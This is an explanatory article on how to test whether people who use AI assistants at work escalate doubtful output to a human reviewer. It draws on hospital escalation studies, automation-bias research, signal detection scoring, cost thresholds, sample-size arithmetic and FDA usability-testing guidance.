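# Testing whether users of AI systems call in a human when they should

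## What it means to escalate, and when a user should

People who use AI systems at work often have standing instructions to pass doubtful output to someone else, such as a colleague, supervisor, lawyer or doctor, which is usually called escalation. To test whether users escalate, researchers and developers give them AI output of known quality, or observe them at work, and record which cases they escalate. The methods draw on older research into pilots who supervise cockpit automation and nurses who decide when to call for help.

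Suppose an adviser at a local office of Citizens Advice, a charity that gives people in England and Wales free one-to-one advice, is helping a client who has just lost a disability benefit. The client asks how long she has to challenge the decision. The adviser asks an AI assistant, which replies with a few tidy paragraphs and a link to the right government page. The reply gives the limit as three months, when it is usually one. Nothing on the screen looks odd, and four more clients are waiting. The adviser could reach a supervisor with one click in the same chat program.

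The client is imaginary, but the set-up is close to a real one. Caddy, an assistant that a British government AI team built with Citizens Advice offices around Manchester, searches a few trusted sources and drafts a reply for the adviser. According to Stanford Justice Innovation, a supervisor then reviews, edits and approves the draft. The government's project page, *Caddy*, gives early results from a randomised trial: 80% of the responses were good enough to go to advisers without revision, and a validated reply took about four minutes. The other 20% needed revision, which may have meant correcting a wrong fact or only a clumsy sentence. Because a supervisor checks every draft, Caddy's advisers never have to decide which ones need checking. Where an organisation can't spare a supervisor for every answer, the user has to make that choice, and the tests try to measure it.

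### Escalation and its neighbours

For a user of AI, escalation means passing an AI output, or the decision it bears on, to another person for review. Hospitals have a similar term. *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting* defines escalation of care as recognising that a patient is deteriorating and telling a senior colleague, which results in a plan for the patient. Both meanings require a second person, which separates escalation from several other sensible responses to a bad answer.

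An adviser who looks up the deadline on the government page is checking the output. This is often better than escalating, because it quickly answers the question. But people also check when their job is something else. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), domain experts were asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests, and most of them started by grading all the tests themselves and comparing marks. A count of escalations would not have included this careful checking.

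Overriding also differs from escalating, because the user rejects the output and puts their own answer in its place. A user can also stop an action, for instance by refusing an approval prompt, in which an AI agent asks the user to allow or refuse its next step. This prevents the action, but nobody else has looked at the case. *Spatial Action Review* (2026) presents a dashboard for auditing AI output in electron microscopy that records such responses separately. The supervisor can accept the AI's proposed point on the image, escalate the region for expert review, hold it for a second audit under a stricter threshold, or flag it so that developers revise the model. The log stores each choice along with the threshold in force at the time. Most workplace software keeps less detailed records, and a tester who finds only "accepted" and "not accepted" in the logs can't tell how many users asked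 for help.

Sometimes the AI hands over the case itself. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) describes medical systems that defer selected cases to human experts. A related design withholds advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants made eight decisions. One group got no recommendation on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth, while the control group got advice every time. Such a study can show how abstention changes the way people treat later advice, but not whether they would have called a colleague, because the system picked the cases.

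### Five steps, and how each one fails

After reading the wrong deadline, the adviser has to notice that something may be wrong, judge that the problem exceeds their competence or authority, know whom to ask, ask in time, and pass on what the reviewer needs to correct it. The best observational evidence on such a sequence comes from hospital wards. For *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* (Ede, Kent and colleagues, 2024), an observer shadowed clinical staff at two English hospital trusts for 105 hours and recorded 151 escalations. The paper divides the process into 27 small tasks: fifteen for detecting the patient's deterioration, eight for communicating it and four for the action that followed. Noticing is therefore the most elaborate part, though the counts don't show where people fail most.

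A user who has failed to notice a problem looks like one who is satisfied and working normally. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) gives an example with AI agents, which carry out jobs of several steps on their own. Participants had to judge whether the agent had done the job properly. They judged correctly in 1 of 10 sessions when they looked only at the final output, and in 17 of 23 when they cross-checked it against other evidence, such as the record of the agent's steps. Participants chose how to check, so some of the gap may be because more careful people chose to cross-check. One participant, who saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the final sheet, did not check whether the entries were right and assumed that the agent had succeeded.

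An adviser who does find the three months odd may still think they know benefits law well enough to fix it, and put in a different wrong number. *Learning Out of Hours*, a review of junior doctors' night and weekend work, treats recognising that a situation exceeds one's competence as a separate clinical judgement, so a person can be bad at it while being good at the rest of the job. Authority is different from competence, because an adviser may know the correct deadline and still lack permission to sign off a letter that relies on it.

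Knowing whom to ask can be hard. Ede and colleagues describe a nurse manager who was responsible, on a single shift, for 38 patients under nine different consultants. Working out which team to call took a lot of time. The same problem can arise with software. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to name the person or role that owns each consequential decision, because without an owner an escalation can't end in a verdict that anyone answers for. One sign of the problem is a question posted to a shared channel that no one takes on, even though everyone reads it.

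Late escalation is harder to score than no escalation. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems*, a review of the hospital teams that come to patients in sudden decline, counts it as a failure both when staff never call the team and when they call late relative to the patient's actual decline. A test that records only whether someone escalated would count the late call as a success. It would also wrongly credit the adviser for asking the supervisor after the client has gone home with the wrong date.

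*Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) reviews 18 interview and observation studies from seven countries to explain why people who have noticed a problem still don't call for help. All the studies concerned wards with some system for spotting and responding to deterioration, usually with written criteria for calling. The barriers included fear, hierarchy, unclear accountability, overconfidence, lack of confidence and the behaviour of the response team when it arrived. The review also cites research on serious adverse events in which staff had strictly followed the escalation protocol in only 8% of instances, so a written instruction to escalate is evidently not enough on its own.

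Finally, the reviewer needs enough information to judge the AI's answer. Hospitals have traced failed referrals to incomplete information, and many use a fixed format for the call, SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). An adviser who forwards the AI's answer with "does this look OK?" gives the supervisor the same fluent text but no reasons to doubt it. A better message would include the client's question, the answer, its source, and the sentence that seems wrong.

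### Who decides that a case needed review

Testers need a reference standard, an independent judgement of which outputs needed human review, to count missed escalations (cases that needed review and did not get it) and unneeded ones. They also need it to calculate sensitivity, the share of cases needing review that the user escalated, and the false-escalation rate, the share of cases not needing review that the user escalated. Testers commonly set the standard using a rule, a panel of experts, the later outcome, or a planted error, which is a fault they deliberately put into the AI's output.

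A hard case shows the differences. Suppose the assistant gives the right deadline this time, one month, but links to a page about a different benefit. The client's claim also has an unusual history. A prudent adviser asks the supervisor, who confirms the deadline. Did the case need review?

Judged by its outcome, the case did not need escalating, because the answer was correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises two objections to grading people this way. The outcome is known only afterward, so it can't guide the user's choice. The same decision can also be graded right in one case and wrong in an identical one, as when two loan applications have the same features and get the same AI recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. The paper proposes grading the user's strategy instead, so that relying on the AI is appropriate when one would expect it to do better than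 the human, given what is known beforehand.

The reasoning behind that comparison between the user and the AI also applies to a third party, the human reviewer. Let *p* be the chance that the output is faulty given everything the user can see, *d* the chance that a reviewer would catch the fault, *L* the loss if the fault gets through, and *c* the cost of the review. Leaving aside what the user could do alone, escalation is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of error at 5%, a missed deadline would cost the client £2,000, the supervisor catches nine errors in ten, and a review costs £15 in staff time. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.9 × £2,000, or £90. That is more than the cost of the review, so the adviser should ask, even though 19 out of 20 such answers will be fine.

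*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures mistakes by the payoff lost rather than by their distance from the ideal behaviour, so choosing the slightly worse of two options with nearly the same expected payoff is hardly an error. In escalation, a user who skips a £15 review worth £16 would lose only £1, but a plain count of mistakes would give that lapse the same weight as one that loses a client's benefit. Measuring the loss requires values for *p* and *L*, which nobody knows in most workplaces.

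An expert panel in effect estimates them by judgement. It gets the hard case right provided the experts see only what the user saw. If they first learn that the deadline was correct, hindsight will bias them towards the outcome standard. They also have to agree on whose position they are judging from, because an answer that a trainee should send on may be one that a specialist should fix. Experts also disagree, so a panel's verdict on borderline cases depends partly on who sits on it.

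A fixed rule avoids the argument over whether a user should have escalated. If the office requires review of every answer that contains a legal deadline, the prudent adviser was right, and so was anyone who followed the rule without thinking. The ward study by Ede and colleagues shows the drawback. The rule there was an early warning score, which staff calculate from a patient's vital signs. Of the 151 escalations, 77 did not start from the score but from other concerns, such as bleeding, infection or chest pain. One of the most common types of call was the "informative escalation", which staff often made because a score had triggered, though they had little concern about the patient. A test that uses such a rule as its standard measures whether users follow the rule, which is useful to know only to the extent that the rule is good.

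Planting errors gives testers the firmest knowledge of when a user should escalate, because they made the fault and know the right response. But they may then assume that every output they left unchanged needed no review, and count a user's prudent escalation as a false alarm. They can also plant a fault that no reasonable user could have suspected, and record a missed escalation that an expert panel would excuse. Having a panel review both the planted and the unchanged outputs before the test prevents most of these mistakes. This takes expert time, which is presumably why testers are tempted to skip it.

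### From usability test to pilot

Human factors testing means studying how people perform with a piece of equipment, including the errors its design leads them to make. In one form, the usability test, representative users do set tasks with a product while testers record errors and their causes, which particularly interest regulators of medical devices. A simulation imitates the job more fully but uses invented cases, so a planted error can't hurt anyone. A pilot is a limited deployment in real work. The British government's chatbot for its public website, GOV.UK Chat, went through several of these stages. According to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the team ran three internal phases, including an exercise in which colleagues tried to break the system, then tested with a dozen users, and then invited 1,000 people to a live private pilot. *5 things we learned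 testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) describes later rounds that combined the methods. The team observed 12 people using the chatbot in an app and, in other work, analysed 4,764 user journeys. Researchers can learn why someone trusted a bad answer by watching a dozen people, but they need thousands of journeys to estimate how often a rare event happens, and the logs seldom show why it did.

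### Complacency and automation bias

Aviation researchers were studying how people handle an automated system's lapses decades before chatbots. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the switching one. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

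Complacency in this sense is a drop in monitoring that comes with steady automation and competing work. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise describes it as occurring when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An adviser with four clients waiting is in that position, so a test that gives participants one AI answer at a time and nothing else to do will probably make them look more alert than they are at work.

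Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her collaborator Kathleen Mosier developed the idea in research for NASA. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on that work, distinguishes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it, from commission errors, where they follow the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In one experiment, 80 students did a simulated flight task with 100 events that required a response. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always accurate.

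People missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events with the aid and 0.18 without it. (Skitka's text gives 65% accuracy with the aid, but 2.44 misses in six is 59%.) They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even with the correct reading in front of them. Participants underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 81% when it was 94%, so blind faith is a poor explanation for these errors. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The aid was still worth having overall, because people responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events with it and 84 without it.

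In a second experiment, Skitka tested ways to reduce both kinds of error. Adding a second crew member reduced neither, so a colleague is no safeguard if neither person sees a reason to speak up. Telling participants that they must verify what the aid told them made no difference either, nor did showing the word "Verify" on the display. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors.

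Whether all this carries over to chatbots is partly a matter of argument. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that the effect is stronger with chatbots, because a fluent, coherent recommendation reduces the effort readers put into thinking of another interpretation and so makes them more likely to accept it uncritically. That seems plausible, but an important difference is that the students in the flight tasks never needed another person, because they could look at perfect gauges on the left of the same screen.

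### The steps that tests leave out

Much of the newer research on AI advice shares this feature. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, meaning that they could tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Participants were novices in 20 of them. Accepting wrong advice was scored as over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. These scores measure noticing, the first of the five steps, but little of the other four.

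An example in *In Search of Verifiability* shows that a person can score well on reliance and still need help. Avery and Blake classify images with an AI that is right 10% of the time, and both can always tell when it is right. They accept those answers and classify the other 90% of the images themselves. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, gets 82% right overall, and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, gets 55%. Both show near-perfect reliance by the usual measure. Blake should clearly ask someone for help, perhaps Avery, but the measure doesn't record whether that happens.

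Medicine does little better, even though calling a senior colleague is routine there. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in healthcare. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 relied on clinicians' self-reports and 17 observed their behaviour. Only six of the 140 proposed governance frameworks covering matters such as roles and escalation pathways. Strong and colleagues recommend that future evaluations record behaviour as well as trust ratings, including advice-taking, override and escalation.

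## How escalation is scored

A tester can sort each output into one of four outcomes by comparing a complete record of escalations with a reference standard. The table shows these outcomes for a hypothetical group of benefits advisers who receive 1,000 answers from an AI assistant. Twenty of the answers are faulty and need review. The advisers escalate 60% of those and 10% of the rest.

| | Needed review (20) | Did not need review (980) |
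|---|---|---|
| Escalated (110) | 12 needed escalations | 98 unneeded escalations |
| Not escalated (890) | 8 missed escalations | 882 answers rightly used without review |

One column gives the sensitivity, 12 out of 20, and the other gives the false-escalation rate, 98 out of 980. The top row gives the share of escalations that were needed, 12 out of 110, or 11%. A supervisor can work out only this last figure from their inbox, because the missed cases never reach it. They see about eight needless messages for every useful one, so they may well conclude that the advisers ask too often.

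The share of escalations that are needed depends heavily on the base rate of faults. If 200 of the 1,000 answers were faulty instead of 20, the same advisers would make 120 needed escalations and 80 unneeded ones, so 60% would be needed. Testers often plant many errors to save time, which makes this share much higher than it would be in live work. Sensitivity and the false-escalation rate carry over better, though not perfectly, since people tend to become less watchful when faults are rare. Overall accuracy is the least useful figure, because with 20 faulty answers an adviser who never escalated would score 98%, while these advisers handled 894 of the 1,000 answers correctly and so scored 89.4%.

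### Telling good answers from bad

Someone may catch more faults because they have got better at recognising them, or because they now escalate more answers of every kind, faulty or sound. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes each case as producing some amount of evidence in the person's mind. For an adviser, this evidence would be doubt about an answer. Faulty answers raise more doubt on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. The adviser escalates whenever the doubt passes a personal cut-off, called the criterion.

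The measure *d'* ("d-prime") is the distance between the average doubt for faulty answers and for sound ones, in standard deviations. The measure *c* is the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between those averages. Testers calculate both from the two column rates:

*d'* = z(sensitivity) − z(false-escalation rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-escalation rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0. Most spreadsheets have a function for it. For the advisers, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a *d'* of about 1.53 and a *c* of about 0.51. A *d'* of zero would mean they could not tell faulty answers from sound ones. A positive *c* means they lean against escalating.

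Suppose a manager tells the advisers to ask more often, and sensitivity rises to 80%. If *d'* has stayed at 1.53, the false-escalation rate must have risen to about 24%. The advisers now catch 16 faults instead of 12, but they also send 239 sound answers for review instead of 98. Their *c* has dropped to −0.07 because they ask more readily, but they are no better at telling good answers from bad. If training had instead raised sensitivity to 80% while the false-escalation rate stayed at 10%, *d'* would have risen to 2.12.

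A test made up entirely of faulty outputs can't distinguish the memo from the training, because a false-escalation rate can only be calculated from sound outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a work-sample test of AI skills, where scoring only the errors that candidates catch rewards suspicion. The test therefore also includes true but surprising statements, which candidates have to leave alone while correcting the errors. The same method would suit an escalation test, where a correct deadline that looks too short would show whether an adviser escalates anything that looks odd.

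Knowing which of the two has changed helps in choosing a remedy. Quality inspectors in factories often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in criterion, so training inspectors to see defects better would be the wrong remedy. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the theory as a general way to study how people detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual scores for accuracy and agreement with the AI can hide a change in how much evidence users want before they act.

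The calculation assumes that doubt follows a normal curve with the same spread for faulty and sound answers. A tester can't check this from yes-or-no choices alone, because they give only one pair of rates. Also asking users to rate their concern on, say, a six-point scale gives several pairs, which is enough to check the assumption.

Perfect scores cause a different problem, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of escalations in each column and 1 to the column total. A user who escalates all ten planted errors and none of twenty sound outputs then gets a *d'* of 3.67. With five planted errors and ten sound outputs, a perfect performance gives only 3.07. Testers should therefore compare corrected scores only between tests of the same length.

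### When review is worth its cost

How readily the advisers ought to ask depends on what the mistakes cost. The rule from the missed deadline also gives a threshold for *p*, the chance that the answer is faulty. Because *d'* and *c* now have other meanings, let *r* be the chance that review finds the fault and *C* the cost of the review, and keep *L* for the loss from an uncaught fault. Review pays when *prL* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

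*p* > *C*/(*rL*)

With a £15 review, a £2,000 loss and a supervisor who catches nine faults in ten, the threshold is 15 ÷ (0.9 × 2,000), or 0.83%. An adviser should ask for a review whenever the chance of a fault is above about 1 in 120. A review that costs more than *rL*, the catch rate times the loss, is never worth having, even for an answer that is certainly wrong.

Weather forecasters have long used a simpler version without *r*. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI forecasting system, cites work from 1952 and 1977 for the rule that a person should take protective action whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds *C*/*L*. Medicine has a version with two thresholds. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one probability of disease at which a test becomes worthwhile and another at which a doctor should treat without testing. An adviser who could look up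 the deadline is in a similar position, because the lookup takes much less effort than the review and can be done first.

Reviewers can also make a correct answer wrong, which the formula above leaves out. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for this by assigning every reviewed item a fixed chance of being wrong after review. Under this rule, review is worthwhile when *p* exceeds that chance plus *C*/*L*. If 1% of the supervisor's reviewed answers are wrong, the adviser's threshold rises to 1.75%, about double the earlier figure. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) calculates that, for an environmental classification task, sending cases to a reviewer is better than leaving them all to the AI only if the reviewer is right at least 93% of the time.

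The costs also determine the best criterion for a user with a given *d'*. The general formula, which Peh and colleagues include in their paper, multiplies the ratio of sound to faulty outputs by the ratio of the costs of the two mistakes. For the advisers, an unneeded escalation wastes £15 and a missed one forgoes £1,785 (the £1,800 expected saving less the £15 review). With 49 sound answers for every faulty one, the result is 49 × 15 ÷ 1,785, or 0.41. An adviser should escalate when their degree of doubt is at least 0.41 times as likely to come from a faulty answer as from a sound one, which corresponds to a *c* of −0.58. The next table compares the expected results per 1,000 answers.

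| Policy | Reviews | Faults that get through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 20 | £40,000 |
| Advisers as they are (*c* = 0.51) | 110 | 9.2 | £20,050 |
| Same *d'*, best criterion (*c* = −0.58) | 435 | 3.6 | £13,700 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 2 | £19,000 |

At these prices, the advisers ask too rarely, not too often as the supervisor thought. They should escalate about 42% of the sound answers to catch 91% of the faulty ones, even though only 4% of their escalations would be needed. Their present choices cost slightly more than reviewing everything, which is a point in favour of Caddy's design of having a supervisor check every draft.

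Reviewing everything would fill a supervisor's week with 1,000 reviews, though, and leave other advisers waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the cost of this delay to that of the reviewer's time, which raises the threshold. If each review also cost other clients £30 in waiting time, the threshold would be 2.5%, above the 2% base rate, and reviewing everything would be worse than reviewing nothing. An office with a fixed number of review slots does best to fill them with the cases that offer the largest expected savings, so each extra slot is worth less than the one before.

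Users rarely know *p*, and overestimating the AI's reliability is worse than underestimating it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks an AI's draft alone. Suppose that finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600. Checking then saves time on average if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. When errors are common enough that the worker checks despite either misjudgment, believing the AI ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, and believing it ten times less reliable loses about seven. The figures rest on an assumed curve for how quickly people find defects, but they suggest that an unsure user should lean towards calling in a human.

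In Lijo's model, a worker who knows the AI's error rate checks less as the AI improves, and lets through the same share of defects until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked. So if an office finds as many escaped defects after an upgrade as before, it can't assume that its staff have become careless.

### How many cases a test needs

The advisers' sensitivity of 60% came from only 20 faulty answers. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 36% to 81%. To estimate a sensitivity *s* to within *h* either way, a tester needs roughly

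*n* = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *h*²

independent faulty cases. For a sensitivity near 80% and a margin of ten percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.01, or about 62. Comparing two designs takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 60% and 80%, each group needs about 80 faulty cases.

At a base rate of 2%, a tester would have to collect about 3,100 live outputs to find 62 faulty ones. Someone would also have to judge all of those outputs, including the ones that nobody escalated, because those include the missed cases. The false-escalation rate is much easier to estimate, since the same collection would contain more than 3,000 sound outputs, enough to estimate a rate of 10% to within about one percentage point. Planting errors avoids the shortage of faulty cases, which is a large part of its appeal.

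Most tests give each user several cases, and the results aren't independent, because a careless user will tend to miss more than one. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of cases they would otherwise need by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of faulty cases per user and ρ is the correlation between results from the same user. ρ is 0 if a user's results are no more alike than results from different users, and 1 if each user catches either all of their faulty cases or none.

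Suppose ρ is 0.2. With two faulty cases per user, the tester needs about 75 cases from 38 users. With ten per user, the design effect is 2.8, and the requirement rises to about 174 cases from 18 users, or 8,700 outputs in live work. Each additional case per user helps less, because even an unlimited number of cases from one user provides no more information than five independent cases. The test would therefore need at least 13 users, however many cases each one handled.

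The same problem arises with the faults. If 62 advisers all see the same wrong deadline, the tester can estimate well how often advisers escalate that deadline, but learns little about how often they escalate invented citations or missing warnings. Peh and colleagues point to earlier research on performance tests in education, in which people's scores depended heavily on which tasks they happened to get. *Financial Document Recognition* similarly warns that treating several invoices from one supplier's template as independent can badly understate the uncertainty.

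Small tests with perfect results are especially easy to misread. Suppose 15 users each receive one planted error and all 15 escalate it. If the true miss rate were *q*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *q*)¹⁵, which is still 5% when *q* is 18%. The result is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 18% at the usual 95% confidence level. After *n* cases without a miss, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or very roughly 3/*n*.

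Showing that users miss fewer than 5% of faults takes 59 cases with no misses, and showing that they miss fewer than 1% takes 299. The same arithmetic applies to an office that wants to stop checking its AI entirely. In Lijo's example, showing that the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold would take 352 audited drafts with no errors.

### Time to escalation and the handover

Time to escalation is hard to score because users who never escalate have no time to record. For example, ten advisers might receive the same faulty answer. Six ask the supervisor, after three minutes on average, and four never ask. After training, the six behave as before and two of the others ask after 15 minutes. The average time to escalation has doubled to six minutes, even though the advisers have improved, with eight now asking instead of six.

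A better measure is the share of users who escalate while human help is still useful. If the appointment lasts 20 minutes, that share has risen from 60% to 80%. Where there is no natural deadline, a tester can plot the share of users who have escalated by each minute, counting those who never escalate in the total.

The tester also has to decide when to start timing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates noticing a problem from intervening, and asks whether the cues to a problem reach the overseer in time. It would be unfair to mark an adviser down for the minutes before anything on the screen looked wrong. If users also note when they first had doubts, the tester can tell slow noticing from reluctance to bother the supervisor, though asking for such notes may itself make people more alert. The score shouldn't reward speed alone. Peh and colleagues record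 candidates' times but don't score them, because someone who sends on the AI's work unread will always finish first. Rewarding speed would also favour an adviser who escalates everything without reading it.

The quality of the handover affects *r*, the chance that review finds the fault. Suppose the supervisor has a 90% chance of spotting the wrong deadline if the user's message quotes the doubtful sentence and its source, but only a 50% chance if it just asks "does this look OK?" At a 5% chance of error, the vaguer message reduces the expected saving from the review from £90 to £50. A tester can measure *r* directly by giving the users' messages to reviewers who have not seen the cases and counting how many faults they find. The reviewers should also receive some sound answers, so that they don't learn to find fault with everything. *Financial Document Recognition* lists suitable measures,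 including how often reviewers accept a known error, how often they "correct" something that was right, and how many cases they leave unresolved.

Scoring with a checklist takes less work. Peh and colleagues apply a condition they call decision rights, which requires the candidate to leave someone else's decision unmade and pass it to its owner "with what is known". Their markers award an objective only when all the evidence for it is present. For an adviser, the checklist should include the reason for doubt, because that exposes lucky escalations. For example, an adviser might forward an answer containing a wrong deadline because the client's name looked misspelt. The outcome table counts this as a needed escalation, but the adviser would have missed the wrong deadline if the name had looked right.

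Organisations may want to combine sensitivity, speed and handover quality into one score. *Financial Document Recognition* proves that any weighted average can rank a system above one that does better on the most important measure. Setting a minimum for each measure avoids this, provided testers choose the minimums before seeing the results.

### Measures of reliance on advice

A tester might consider borrowing measures from research on AI advice. The simplest describe only users' behaviour. Switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the AI's answer, and weight of advice is how far a user's numerical estimate moves towards the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes such measures from the harder task of determining whether people relied on the AI when they should have. Measures of over-reliance and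 under-reliance come closer to doing this because they take into account whether the advice was correct. But a user who rejects wrong advice may simply have disagreed with it from the start.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) compares the user's final decision with their first answer. Its measure has two parts. Relative AI reliance is how often users switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users kept their first answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. For example, if a time limit is one month, an adviser who first answers one month and keeps that answer after the AI says three months adds to relative self-reliance.

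A third approach measures how much the AI sways people, for better or worse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) expresses this effect as odds ratios. It calls it "beneficial over-reliance" when a user drops a wrong answer for the AI's correct one.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* comes closest to the split between *d'* and *c*. It compares the real user with an ideal user who follows the AI equally often, but always in the cases where following it is best. The difference in their performance is the discrimination loss. The reliance loss is the further gap between that ideal user and one who also follows the AI the right amount. The paper uses this split to explain a puzzle in earlier experiments. Teams of people and AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggested that people relied on it too little, yet most of the lost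 performance came from people accepting the AI's mistakes.

For testing escalation, the most important difference between these measures is how they handle cases where the user and the AI are both wrong.

| Measure | What it captures | When user and AI are both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | How often users give way to the AI | Counts only if their wrong answers differ |
| Over-reliance | Acceptance of wrong advice | Counts acceptance as the user's error |
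| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | Switching, or holding firm, when one side is right | Leaves the case out |
| Dominance (odds ratios) | Help or harm from the AI's influence | Calls acceptance "detrimental reliance" |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Payoff lost by following the wrong side | Finds no better choice between the two |

These are the cases in which a user most needs another person. The decision-theoretic framework would be the easiest to extend to include a human reviewer. A tester could add asking the reviewer as a third option, subtract the cost of review from its payoff, and calculate how much the user loses by not asking.

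The choice of measure can also change what an experiment appears to show. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If most of the advice in a test is correct, people who become more willing to follow all of it will get a higher overall score.

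There is still no standard measure. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported plain accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 8 under-reliance. Most tasks had two possible answers, but Raees and Papangelis note that output from generative AI often has no single correct version to score against. In 20 of the experiments, users decided before they saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. The newer measures need that first answer, but giving it may make people think harder than they would at work, where the AI's draft is usually the first thing they read.

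## Usability tests before release: what regulators ask for, and a test with draft replies to patients

Medical device makers have run usability tests for years because regulators want evidence that people can use a device safely, not just that it works. The procedure originated with equipment such as infusion pumps and blood glucose meters, but it suits AI output well enough if the test includes some wrong output.

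### From risk analysis to final test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends, but does not require, a sequence of analyses and tests for a device's interface, which includes its labels, instructions and training as well as its screen. The international standard IEC 62366-1 describes much the same sequence. Both are concerned with use errors. The FDA defines a use error as something a user does or fails to do, contrary to what the manufacturer expected, that leads to a result the user didn't expect and that could cause harm. A fault in the device can contribute but can't be the only cause. Sending a patient a wrong AI-drafted reply would seem to qualify, since the user was supposed to catch the fault.

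The manufacturer starts with a use-related risk analysis. To do this, the manufacturer describes the users, the places where they will work and the interface, then breaks the job into tasks and lists what someone could get wrong in each. The FDA's example for a blood glucose meter has seven tasks. The first few are physical, such as inserting the test strip, and the last two are interpreting the reading and deciding what to do about it. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm, which includes compromised medical care.

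The FDA classes a task as critical based on how severe the harm from an error could be, however unlikely the error. Its reason is that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, and many errors surprise analysts when they first watch people use the device. To apply the cost rule for escalation, though, testers need the chance of a fault, which they rarely know. Under the FDA's approach, a draft reply that could kill a patient deserves a test even if nobody knows whether the AI writes such a reply one time in a hundred or one time in a million.

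Formative tests come next, and help designers improve the interface while it is still easy to change. In an informal test, a few people may try a mock-up, think aloud, and stop to discuss whatever confuses them. Company staff can take part, though they may know the device too well or hesitate to criticise it. When a test reveals a hazard, the preferred remedy is a redesign that makes the error impossible or less likely. Protective measures such as alerts come second. Warnings and training come last, because they depend on people remembering them. Skitka's flight experiments support that order, since showing "Verify" on the display made no difference.

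The FDA calls the last usability test before release human factors validation testing, and IEC 62366-1 calls it summative evaluation. Participants should represent the real users, the interface should be the final design, the conditions should be realistic, and the test should cover every critical task. The manufacturer defines success for each task beforehand. Thinking aloud is acceptable in earlier tests but not in this one, because people don't do it at work. The test also shouldn't follow straight after training, because people forget some of what they learn. The FDA suggests a gap of a lunch break to a day or more.

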